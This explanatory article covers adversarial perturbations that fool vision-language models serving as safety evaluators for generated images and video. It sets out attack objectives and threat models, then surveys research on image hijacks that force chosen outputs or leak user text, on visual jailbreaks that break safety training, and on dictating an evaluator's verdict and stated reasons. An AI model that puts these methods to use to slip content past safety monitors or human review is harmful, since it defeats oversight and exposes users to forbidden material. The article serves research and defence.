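# Imperceptible perturbations that mislead AI evaluators of images and sound

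## AI evaluators of images and sound, and what an adversarial perturbation is

Companies that run image, video and speech generators use other AI models, called evaluators, to describe, score or flag each output for a human reviewer. Many image evaluators are vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Audio-language models can do the same job for sound. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image or recording, found by optimisation, that causes such a model to make a mistake.

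Suppose a generator makes a photorealistic picture of a man with an open wound, on a service that forbids gore. Anybody who looked at the picture would see the violation. But someone has slightly changed the shade of nearly every pixel to mislead the evaluator, which labels the picture a harmless portrait. The reviewer doesn't see it, because they open only the pictures that the evaluator flags.

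### Who looks at what

Real services work roughly as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes. A language model first screens the text of a request. A multimodal safety model then checks any images the user has supplied and, before the user sees it, the finished picture. If it finds a violation, the service withholds the picture. Human reviewers have a later and narrower role. For biological misuse, OpenAI combines them with automated systems, and it uses the safety model's analysis of images as one signal of repeated abuse.

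OpenAI applied such checks to several frames of each video from its Sora generator and to a transcript of the audio, with human review "focused on the highest-impact harms", according to its *Creating with Sora safely*. The system card for OpenAI's *Sora 2* also lists written descriptions of the scene among the safety models' inputs. A safety model that reads a transcript or a description depends on another model to transcribe the audio or describe the scene correctly, so a perturbation could cause an error at more than one point.

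OpenAI tested its image safeguards on prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. With the version it calls Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in a violating image that the safeguards missed. About one in twenty of the Sunburst prompts that did not end in a safe image therefore got through. With the version it calls Flare, 1.41% of prompts ended in a missed violating image. These results concern difficult requests and apply to altered pixels only loosely, if at all. The results were also labeled automatically, and OpenAI warns that the labels may contain errors.

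Evaluators also miss errors when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) introduced errors into good images and written answers, such as a shadow that points towards the light or a misspelt shop sign. Human annotators confirmed that each error deserved a lower score. Four models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then graded the results and in some settings missed more than half of the errors. They did better when they could compare the flawed and good versions side by side, but a reviewer of new output seldom has an error-free version for comparison. Khan and colleagues also call their edits "perturbations", but these are mistakes in a picture's content that a person can see, whereas an adversarial perturbation leaves the visible content unchanged.

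### How an image judge reaches a score

An evaluator that gives a score is called a judge. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) sorts judges into three groups by how they get a number from a model that produces words.

In the simplest arrangement the judge puts a single yes-or-no question to the model. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in its answer, and the judge takes the probability of "yes" as the score:

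s = P("yes" | image, question)

If the question is whether the picture complies with the policy, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, the safety score is 20 out of 100. Some judges use the opposite question, whether the picture contains anything harmful, so a low probability of "yes" gives a high safety score. In both cases the score is continuous, so even a slight shift in the model's probabilities changes it.

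Other judges break the criterion into many small questions. To check a picture against the request "a red car beside a barn", a judge can ask whether there is a car, whether the car is red and whether it stands beside a barn. To check a rule against gore, it can ask whether the picture shows a person, whether there is an open wound, and so on through the conditions of the rule. Each answer yields a sub-score, and a fixed procedure combines them:

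s = Agg(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

How an evaluator combines its answers matters to an attacker. One wrong answer barely changes an average over ten questions, but if a rule counts as broken only when all its conditions hold, a single false "no" is enough for the picture to pass.

The third approach is to give the model the policy and ask for a written rating, with or without reasons. Software then extracts the number from the reply. Written reasons may sometimes be a safeguard because a reviewer can read them, but they do not always match the number. Khan and colleagues found evaluators that identified an error in their explanation but did not lower the score for it. A reviewer who sorts a queue by score would not come across that explanation.

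All three procedures begin with a model that turns pixels into an internal representation and answers from that. Wang and colleagues inflated scores under all three by changing only the image.

### How small is small

Write v for the original image and δ for the perturbation. The evaluator receives v + δ. The budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker allows to any one value in the input:

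|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

The attacker looks for the δ that pushes the evaluator's output furthest in the wrong direction within that limit. The definition is the same for sound, except that δ changes waveform samples instead of pixel values.

Wang and colleagues set ε at 8/255. The denominator comes from the way computers commonly store pictures. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, and each number runs from 0 (none of the colour) to 255 (all of it). An ε of 8/255 lets each number move up or down by at most 8, or about 3.1% of the range. For example, a red value of 200 can end up anywhere between 192 and 208.

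That limit allows only a small change to any single pixel, but it leaves many ways to change the whole picture because all the numbers may change at once. An image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. With up to 17 permitted values for each, the number of different pictures within the budget can have more than 960,000 digits. The attacker needs only one picture that changes the evaluator's answer, though almost all of them would not.

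The budget limits the numerical size of the change, but it does not guarantee that nobody will notice it. For example, a faint pattern is easier to spot in a photo of clear sky than in one of gravel.

### Why random noise does so little

Researchers were studying such changes before the models that now act as evaluators existed. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts demonstrations against spam filters in 2004 among the early cases. In 2013 two groups independently treated the search for a misleading input as an optimisation problem, a method that shaped the field. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), from the group at Google and several universities, named these inputs "adversarial examples".

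"Intriguing properties of neural networks" poses the problem of finding the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier output a chosen wrong label. Its method made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of different photographs "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in pixel brightness. Many of the altered images also misled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data.

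Szegedy and colleagues also showed that adversarial perturbations mislead a classifier far more effectively than random noise. When they added noise so heavy that people could hardly read the handwritten digits in the images, the classifier still got 51% right. It got none right when they altered digits by optimisation, although these changes were only about a sixteenth as large.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a little arithmetic. Imagine a model that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. Let the weights have an average size of m, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the weights moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the total. Each move adds about εm, and together they add

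ε × m × n

The budget limits ε but not n, so in a large image many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output. With random noise, about half the changes raise the total and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The remaining change is typically about ε × m × √n if the weights are all of similar size. A 512 by 512 image has 786,432 values, so √n is about 887, and the deliberately chosen change moves the total nearly 900 times as far as a typical random change with the same budget.

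Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not simple sums, behave enough like sums over short distances for the argument to apply to them too. In support, they changed an ImageNet classifier's answer with a perturbation the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. This may not be the whole explanation. NIST lists another possible explanation, that models rely on image features that do not match what people perceive.

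### Visible text and hidden messages

People confuse adversarial perturbations with noise and with text written in the image. A vision-language model can read text, so a caption such as "a peaceful garden" laid over a violent scene might influence what it reports, but a person can also see the caption and would probably find it odd. Wang and colleagues tested noise, overlaid text and optimised perturbations on the same harmful images. Noise and text each changed the safety scores by at most about six points out of 100, in either direction, while the strongest perturbation raised one judge's score by 55 points.

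Hidden messages are more similar to perturbations, since people cannot see them either. OpenAI embeds an invisible watermark called SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, in pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5 to help establish where they came from. A watermark is found by a detector built for that purpose, whereas a perturbation need not encode any message and works on a model whose makers never meant it to respond to such patterns. Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography" (steganography is the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking material), in which the model responds to the faint signal that best matches its weights, even when much stronger signals are present.

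### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker can change

The arithmetic above assumed a white-box attacker, who can read the target model's weights and compute its gradients, which show how the output would respond to a change in each input value. NIST defines the white-box case more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and regards it as a test against the worst case. Anyone can compute the gradients of an evaluator whose weights are public.

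In the black-box case, the attacker cannot see inside the model. They may or may not be able to submit images and read the answers. They may optimise the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they can access, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

Researchers call the range between these cases gray-box, but they define it differently. NIST uses the term for any partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. Wang and colleagues use it for attacks optimised on a public model and aimed at a related one that the attacker has not seen. In their tests, the target was a larger model of the same family. For instance, they made a perturbation on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a Chinese open-weight model, and tried it on the 32-billion-parameter version. Such attacks are a practical concern for any company that builds its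 evaluator on an open model and keeps the finished version private.

The attacker in Wang and colleagues' study can alter only the image. The judge's prompt, the safety policy, the reference text and the scoring procedure stay fixed, but the attacker knows what they are. Wang and colleagues assume this knowledge because people who run public benchmarks usually publish these details. The assumption seems right for a leaderboard but generous for a company's internal moderation, where outsiders may never have seen the prompt. Results that rely on it are better read as showing what a well-informed attacker could do.

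There is little evidence from actual attacks, and the case closest to a review queue comes from another field. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that analysed images and passed the ones it was uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these uncertain samples, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. This is some evidence that simple methods are the more common threat, but it is limited because the researchers searched only the uncertain samples. An optimised perturbation can make a model confidently wrong, and the detector would not have passed such errors to the analysts. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, on handwritten digits and with a far larger budget than 8/255, a network misread 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those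 wrong answers.

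## How small pixel changes alter what a vision-language model reports

A vision-language model has three main parts: a vision encoder that turns the pixels into vectors (lists of numbers), a projection that converts those vectors into the format the language model takes, and the language model itself, which writes the answer. An adversarial perturbation changes only the pixels, so its effect must pass through all three parts to change the answer.

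### From pixels to words

LLaVA-1.5, an open model that researchers often use for such tests, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. Its encoder comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The encoder divides the image into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. It produces one vector for each patch and mixes in information from the other patches, so the vector for a patch of red skin can also reflect that the skin belongs to an arm.

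Other models shorten the list of vectors before passing it on. *Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this step in Qwen2.5-VL, where an image of 448 by 448 pixels yields 1,024 patches. The projection merges them in groups of four, leaving 256 vectors of 3,584 numbers each.

The language model handles these vectors much as it handles the words of the prompt. Write v for the image, t for the prompt and z for the vectors that leave the projection. The model then builds its answer y one token at a time:

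P(y | z, t) = P(y₁ | z, t) × P(y₂ | y₁, z, t) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, z, t) × …

The language model generates each token from the encoder's image vectors, the prompt and the tokens already produced. It has no direct access to the pixels. If a perturbation makes the encoder turn a picture of an open wound into vectors that resemble those of an ordinary portrait, the language model describes a portrait. Its sentences remain grammatical because the perturbation doesn't change its weights.

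The first few words then make the error harder to undo. *CRoPS* (2026), a study of models that describe things absent from an image, found that the later part of a description depends mainly on the text already written. An answer that begins "A smiling man in" will probably go on to describe his jacket and the background. The study concerns ordinary mistakes, not attacks, but the same dependence would help explain why a model can describe in detail a scene that isn't there.

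In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) perturbed a photograph of a military tank, and Granite-Vision, a small open model, described it as an ambulance. They limited the perturbation to 0.05 of the pixel range, or nearly 13/255, and judged the altered picture indistinguishable from the original.

### What the attacker optimises

An attacker needs a number that measures how far the model is from the answer they want. They can use the loss, the same quantity that developers minimise when they train the model:

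L(v, t, y) = −log P(y | z, t)

The loss is low when the model gives answer y a high probability and high when it gives y a low one. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, set out the two usual objectives. In an untargeted attack, the attacker makes the true answer as unlikely as possible:

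maximise L(v + δ, t, y_true), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

In a targeted attack, they choose a false answer and make it as likely as possible:

minimise L(v + δ, t, y_chosen), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

The standard research test is projected gradient descent. It uses the gradient to choose a direction for each pixel value, moves all the values slightly, pulls back any that are now more than ε from the original, and repeats. The method finds a good perturbation but not always the best one, so a model that withstands it may still fail against a stronger search.

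For a judge that asks a yes-or-no question, untargeted and targeted attacks have nearly the same objective, since making "yes" less likely makes "no" more likely. The objectives differ a great deal when the model writes a description. Zini and colleagues tested four open models on 1,000 images at a perturbation budget of 0.05. Untargeted attacks changed the meaning of the description at least 93% of the time on every model. Targeted attacks, which aimed to produce the description of another picture, succeeded between 2% and 41% of the time, depending on the model. Another language model decided which attempts succeeded, so the figures include its mistakes.

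The targeted success rates were low partly because the task was hard. Zini and colleagues paired the pictures at random, so an attack might have had to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. They also optimised against only the encoder. Malik and colleagues optimised through the whole of LLaVA-1.5 towards fixed captions, with a much longer search, and their success rate approached 100%, although on only 25 images. Someone who wants to hide a violation may not need a particular false description, since any description that leaves out the wound could be enough.

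### How tiny changes add up

For a colour image of the size that LLaVA-1.5 accepts, the formula of Goodfellow and colleagues, ε × m × n, gives a concrete figure. The image contains 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that a judge is a simple weighted sum of these values, with weights of average size 0.001. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314, a perturbation aligned with the weights shifts the total by

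0.0314 × 0.001 × 338,688 ≈ 10.6

Random changes within the same budget typically shift it (for weights of equal size) by only

0.0314 × 0.001 × √338,688 ≈ 0.018

If the total is the judge's log-odds of "yes" (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no"), a picture that starts at −5 has a 0.7% chance of a "yes". The aligned perturbation raises the log-odds to 5.6 and the chance to 99.6%. The typical random change leaves the chance at 0.7%.

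### Why models respond to patterns that people miss

Researchers disagree about how much the example explains, because a vision encoder isn't one big sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it explains most of the problem, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. If they are right, truly linear models should have the same weakness, and a single step along the gradient should often be enough to fool a network. Both predictions held in their tests. The error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range. But Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, point to experiments in which networks behaved linearly only over short distances. The linear account also does not explain why training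 would produce weights that respond to patterns people cannot see.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that those patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

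Here E means the average over images. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker who stays within the budget can destroy or reverse that agreement. For example, fur texture might be a robust sign of a cat, while a faint pixel pattern might predict "cat" almost as well but be easy to reverse. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so the classifier uses both kinds of feature.

If this account is right, perturbations contain real information about the classes, and a network should be able to learn from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues took training pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and picked a new class for each at random. They perturbed each picture until a standard classifier assigned it to the new class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "ship". They trained a new classifier on these pictures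 and tested it on unperturbed pictures with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and about 10% for guessing.

They then made the test harder by changing the labels by a fixed rule, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still got 43.7% right. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. These results are hard to explain if perturbations are only meaningless quirks of one network. If the account is right, separately trained models should also share weaknesses, since they learn from similar data.

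Evidence is weaker for another of its predictions, that removing non-robust features from the training pictures should produce a classifier that resists attack. Ilyas and colleagues built such a training set and found a clear improvement in robustness. When Crawford and colleagues tried it, their classifier got 42.2% right under attack at a perturbation limit of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where a network trained directly on perturbed images got 61.6%. They concluded that non-robust features had returned because robust features are partly made of them.

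Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that real features of the data explain every successful perturbation, and Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many they do explain. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether perturbations made on the original also affected the copies. Perturbations that use real features of the data should affect the copies, unlike those that exploit a fault in a single network. When perturbations were limited to 1/255, about 64% of the successful ones hardly affected the copies, compared with 0.2% at a limit of 8/255. Wang and colleagues used the 8/255 limit against image judges, and attacks of that size probably rely mostly on features that other models also use, if the result for small images carries over to bigger models.

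A newer explanation is based on how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles, which is called superposition. As a result, activating one feature slightly activates others. An attacker can nudge many unrelated features at once so that these small side effects add up on the target feature. Small effects add up the same way in the linear example, but there they come from pixels instead of features inside the network.

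This account predicts that perturbations will look like noise, because they combine many unrelated features, and that networks with less overlap between features will be harder to fool. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the second prediction in toy networks that represented 100 features with only 20 units. More overlap generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training them to resist attack reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether more robust versions had less overlap, and an indirect measure suggested that they did.

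More than one of these explanations can be true. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents overlap between features as a sufficient cause of vulnerability but not a necessary one. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this overlap to the account of Ilyas and colleagues. The researchers used an artificial dataset in which they had chosen in advance which features were robust. Training the network against attacks made it drop exactly the non-robust features, which left fewer to pack together. Gorton and Lewis write that no explanation is widely accepted. Most of the evidence comes from toy networks and classifiers much smaller than current evaluators.

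### How much depends on the encoder

A vision-language model adds a language model to the kind of network that these theories describe. Experiments from the past two years suggest that the encoder is still the main weak point. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pushed the encoder's vectors away from their original values without using the language model or the prompt. With pixel changes limited to 4/255, LLaVA-1.5's captioning score, which measures agreement with human-written captions, fell from 115.5 to 7.1. The encoder held only between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models that Zini and colleagues tested.

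Mei and colleagues also proved that a linear projection cannot cancel such an error if it does not flatten any direction completely. If the encoder's vectors change by Δ, the projected vectors change by at least σΔ, where σ is the smallest factor by which the projection scales any vector's length. The proof does not cover LLaVA-1.5, whose projection is not purely linear, but in their measurements the error still passed through.

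Malik and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They made perturbations using the whole of LLaVA-1.5, then compared the projected vectors of each attacked image with those of the original. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.53. Adding random noise to the attacked images raised it to 0.71 and improved the model's answers. Since the noise changed only the image, the improvement suggests that most of the harm was already in the vectors when the language model received them.

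Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues suggest that an attack may cause information about the real scene to fade as it passes through a network's layers. Each layer strengthens some directions in its input and weakens others almost to nothing. In three open models, untargeted attacks tended to move the internal vectors towards the weakened directions, although the attack's objective did not include this. The loss of information may be why it is easier to erase a description than to replace it with a chosen one.

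Arokiaraj and colleagues disagree that the encoder decides the outcome. They conclude that the perturbation corrupts the encoder's output whether or not the attack succeeds, and that the language model then amplifies or suppresses the error. They perturbed 200 photographs to make Qwen2.5-VL produce the caption "A coconut." and tracked the rank of the word "coconut" among the 152,064 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Just after the projection, the word ranked 5,724 places higher than it did for the unaltered photograph when the attack worked, and 3,619 places higher when it failed. By the last layer of the language model, the word was still 3,754 places higher in the successful cases but 1,580 places lower in the failed ones.

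That conclusion needs more support. The researchers counted an image as resistant when an initial attack on the encoder alone fell short, so the groups may have differed before the language model processed them. They also report that after the model produced "A", the rank of "coconut" was exactly 3,488 for all 200 images, with or without a perturbation. They treat this as a fixed property of the model, but it could also be a measurement error. The study covers one model and one caption, and its evidence on the layers is correlational.

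Even so, the language model clearly has some influence. In tests by Mei and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 kept about half of its accuracy on a general set of questions about images under the same perturbation budget that ruined its captions. Some of those answers could probably be guessed from the question alone. Correct answers of that kind are of little use in an evaluator, because they may have nothing to do with the picture.

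### What changes with video

Many models process only a sample of a video's frames. OpenAI, for instance, checks several frames of each Sora video. The encoder processes each sampled frame as it would an image, and perturbations in the other frames have no effect on the result.

How much this hinders an attacker depends on whether they can predict which frames the evaluator will sample. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames. If the evaluator always takes the same eight, an attacker who knows which ones needs to perturb only those. If it picks eight at random, the attacker has to perturb nearly all 240. Even with 228 perturbed, the sample would include at least one clean frame about a third of the time. That could be enough to expose a violation visible throughout the clip, provided that the evaluator flags a video based on a single frame. If it averages over the frames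 or writes one summary of them all, the perturbed frames may outweigh the clean one.

A model that samples frames from a video can also miss content without any attack. Eight evenly spaced frames from a ten-second video are more than a second apart, so a violent image that lasts half a second can fall between two of them.

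## Images that dictate a model's answer or break its safety training

A model that mistakes a tank for an ambulance still responds to the user's question. Some perturbations instead make the model write what the attacker chose in advance, whatever the user asked. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gave such images their name. Several groups were working on similar attacks at the time, but this study compared four kinds of imposed behaviour on the same model.

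### Image hijacks

The objective extends the targeted attack from one question to many. The attacker chooses a behaviour B, a rule that gives the output they want for any prompt t, and looks for a single perturbation that produces it every time:

minimise the sum of L(v + δ, t, B(t)) over many prompts t, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

If B gives the same sentence for every prompt, the picture makes the model repeat that sentence. B can also depend on the prompt, for example by copying the user's words into a command.

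Bailey and colleagues had in mind an AI assistant that reads web pages and can send email. They used images to hijack a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, a 13-billion-parameter language model trained to refuse harmful requests. The first hijack made the model output an exact sentence recommending a malicious website. The second made it write a command that would email the user's text to the attacker, the third made it comply with harmful requests, and the fourth made it answer as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. They tested the hijacks on prompts that had not been used in the optimisation.

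| Largest change per pixel value | Exact sentence | Leaked text | Harmful request | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary picture) | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |
| Text attack, no picture | 13.5% | 0% | 82% | not tested |

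Three of the four hijacks went from almost useless to mostly successful as the image changes grew from 2/255 to 4/255. Other attacks can work with smaller changes. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Schlarmann and Hein in which changes of 1/255 were enough to replace captions with web addresses the attacker chose.

The false belief was much harder to impose. The abstract of *Image Hijacks* claims a success rate above 80% for all four attacks, but this one exceeded 80% only when there was no limit on how much the picture could change. At a limit of 8/255 it succeeded 5% of the time, which is one of the 20 questions in the test. When the attack worked, the model's other answers fitted the false belief, and it named the Tiber as the river beside the tower. The perturbation had much the same effect as a written instruction to place the tower in Rome. A similar perturbation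 could make an evaluator treat a picture as already approved, but the results suggest that it would seldom work if it were small enough to escape notice.

The text attack, which added a string of nonsense to each prompt, scored 13.5%. This understates its success, because Bailey and colleagues counted only exact matches and most of its outputs contained the chosen sentence followed by a few stray words. On harmful requests, it did better than the image attack with the 4/255 limit.

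### Newer attacks, and what happens when the question changes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, used images to make four open models, including Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL, output exact sentences the researchers had chosen. They combined ten pictures with ten target sentences and five prompts, and succeeded 78% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and prompt.

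In another experiment, they asked each model whether an object was present in a picture that plainly showed it. This is closer to what an evaluator does, since judges that split a rule into small questions rely on such answers. The models wrongly said the object was absent less than 7% of the time with unaltered pictures, and about 99% of the time or more with changes of up to 4/255.

At the same budget, the models refused 88% to 97% of ordinary questions they would normally answer. Other perturbations kept a model writing until it reached a 10,000-token limit, which could delay a review queue even if every verdict were correct.

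These attacks can fail when the model is asked a different question, which matters to anyone who writes an evaluator's prompt. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, repeated the 2025 attack and then asked the models different questions about the same altered pictures. On InternVL-2.5, an open Chinese model, the attack's success rate fell from 94% on the original question to 0.1% on unrelated ones. On Qwen2.5-VL, it fell from 86% to 0.3%.

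The researchers traced the failures to attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next word. When an attack still worked on a new question, the picture outweighed the question in some of the model's middle layers, but this pattern had broken down when the attack failed. Because this was only a correlation, they designed an attack to strengthen the pattern. Its success rate on unrelated questions was 96% with InternVL-2.5 and about 66% with Qwen2.5-VL, which supports their explanation.

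Bailey and colleagues' hijacks also worked on new questions, probably because they were optimised over many prompts. Varying the wording of an evaluator's question might therefore stop an attack built for one question, but it is a weak defence against an attacker who expects it. An evaluator that uses the same question for every picture lacks even that protection, because an attacker who knows the question can optimise for it alone.

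### Visual jailbreaks

A visual jailbreak is a picture that makes a safety-trained model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) optimised a picture to make a model more likely to produce a small set of derogatory sentences. They then showed the picture to MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model, together with 40 harmful requests, and read the answers themselves.

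With changes of up to 16/255, the model's compliance with requests for attacks on identity groups rose from 26% to 62%. Its compliance with requests about violence and crime rose from 50% to 80%, although the sentences used to make the picture did not cover those subjects. The perturbation had weakened the model's safety training in general, beyond making it repeat the sentences.

MiniGPT-4 was easy to attack because it already complied with half of the requests about violence and crime when the picture was harmless. Qi and colleagues also attacked a LLaVA model that had stronger safety training. They gave it text openings chosen to provoke toxic continuations, and the most effective picture raised the share of toxic outputs from 9% to 52%.

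In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues made four open vision-language models produce toxic phrases in every attempt. They started from images of random pixels and set no tight limit on the changes, although small changes were enough. They counted an attack as successful if the output contained the target words. In their text experiments, the same kind of check also counted as successes a few outputs in which the model swore and then said it was joking.

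The jailbreak results show that safety training did not protect these models from an image optimised against them. There is little reason to expect the same training to protect a model's verdicts. The results therefore matter for evaluators, even though attacks on a model whose job is to assess harmful content don't usually aim to make it comply with harmful requests.

### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

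Gradient search works well on images because pixel values can change in small steps, and the gradient predicts the effect of a small step fairly well. Stored pixel values are whole numbers, but they are spaced so closely that the attacker can ignore this during the search and round at the end.

Unlike pixel values, words can't be changed in small steps. Replacing "harbour" with any other word is a jump, and a gradient computed at "harbour" may be a poor guide to the effect of that jump. The attacker has to try out replacements, and each one may change the effect of the words around it.

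An attacker also has far fewer texts than pictures to choose from. MiniGPT-4 represents a picture with 32 vectors, as many as it would use for 32 text tokens. Qi and colleagues calculated that the number of possible 32-word texts from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 129 digits, while the number of possible 224-by-224-pixel pictures has more than 362,000. In their experiments, the text attack took about 12 times as much computation as the picture attack and came less close to its objective, even when each pixel value could change by at most 16/255 of its full range.

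Models are still not safe from text attacks. Carlini and colleagues tested two text methods on problems they had already solved by brute force. The better method solved only 11% of them, or 31% when it could use ten times as much text. Its failures against safety-trained models were therefore poor evidence that those models were secure, and they predicted that stronger text attacks would succeed. Bailey and colleagues used a newer text method that succeeded on 82% of harmful requests, which suggests the prediction was right.

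Wang, Wang and colleagues give a mathematical argument that models are more vulnerable through pictures than through text. The argument covers only the first token of the answer, and it compares changing a picture only to replacing words with synonyms. An attacker who can write any text has many more options.

### Disruption, chosen meaning and exact words

Published success rates can measure different outcomes. Suppose an evaluator receives a picture of a man with an open wound, and the attacker wants it to answer "This is a harmless portrait." If the evaluator describes a collage of torn posters, the attack has disrupted the answer. If it describes a man smiling for a photographer, the attack has imposed the chosen meaning. The attack has imposed exact words only if the evaluator repeats the attacker's sentence verbatim.

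*VisInject* measures these outcomes separately. Liu and Lao chose seven target phrases, including an advertisement, a web address and a false claim about an election. They optimised an image towards each phrase, then used a second network to convert it into faint noise that changed ordinary photographs and screenshots by up to 16/255. Four open models, each with fewer than 4 billion parameters, answered routine questions about the altered and unaltered versions, producing 6,615 pairs of answers.

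A program that compared the wording flagged 66.4% of the answers as noticeably changed, and a language model that judged their meaning rated 46.6% as substantially disrupted. Injection, where some of the attacker's content appears in the answer, was far rarer. The language model found any trace of the target in 50 pairs (0.756%) and the exact phrase in two (0.030%).

The models behind this average differed sharply. The wording of almost every answer changed on three of them, but BLIP-2, which made up a third of the pairs, showed no disruption. BLIP-2 compresses each picture into 32 vectors before the language model receives it, and Liu and Lao suggest that this bottleneck may filter out perturbations. But Carlini and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both successfully attacked MiniGPT-4, which has the same kind of component. It seems more likely that, as Liu and Lao also suggest, their second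 network lost whatever part of the signal would have worked on BLIP-2.

The second network probably also explains much of the low injection rate, since it tended to keep the general subject of a phrase but lose its wording. In one case the target phrase asked for a card number, but the model described a shipping bill as a payment receipt and invented details such as an account number and a bank. Wang, Wang and colleagues optimised each picture directly against the model and imposed exact sentences most of the time, including on models from two of the families that Liu and Lao tested. *VisInject* therefore shows that a high disruption rate is weak evidence of an attacker's control over the answer, but not that such control is rare when an attacker has full access to the model.

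### When the picture decides the verdict

In an automated review, the company writes the question and the picture is supposed to be only the evidence. The hijacks show that the picture can override the question, so an attacker can use it to set the review's conclusion.

How much control the attacker needs depends on how the system uses the evaluator's answer. If software searches a description for the word "violation", disrupting the description may be enough. If software expects a fixed label, the attacker must make the evaluator produce that exact label, and a garbled answer may go to a person instead. A forced refusal helps the attacker only if the system lets pictures through when the evaluator gives no verdict.

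An attacker who wants to impose exact words on an evaluator often needs only a single word or number, because that is the whole verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that longer targets were harder to impose. Liu and Lao's two exact matches were both a web address, in answers about a screenshot of computer code. They argue that injection works best when a normal answer would already contain something similar. A prompt that asks for "safe" or "unsafe" makes both words likely even before the attacker alters the image. The 0.030% rate therefore probably greatly understates the risk to such an evaluator, although *VisInject* did not test one.

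An attacker who hijacks an evaluator can also dictate the reasons it gives for its verdict. If the attacker makes it write "no injuries visible, complies with policy", the explanation agrees with the verdict, and a reviewer who reads only the report cannot tell that the attacker dictated both.

Almost all of these results come from white-box attacks on open models with no more than about 13 billion parameters. Bailey and colleagues' images for forcing an exact sentence never worked on models they had not been optimised against, and other attempts to transfer image jailbreaks between models have often failed. In a single test, Liu and Lao gave GPT-4o one of their most successful images. It transcribed the code correctly, and its output mentioned distortion in the image.

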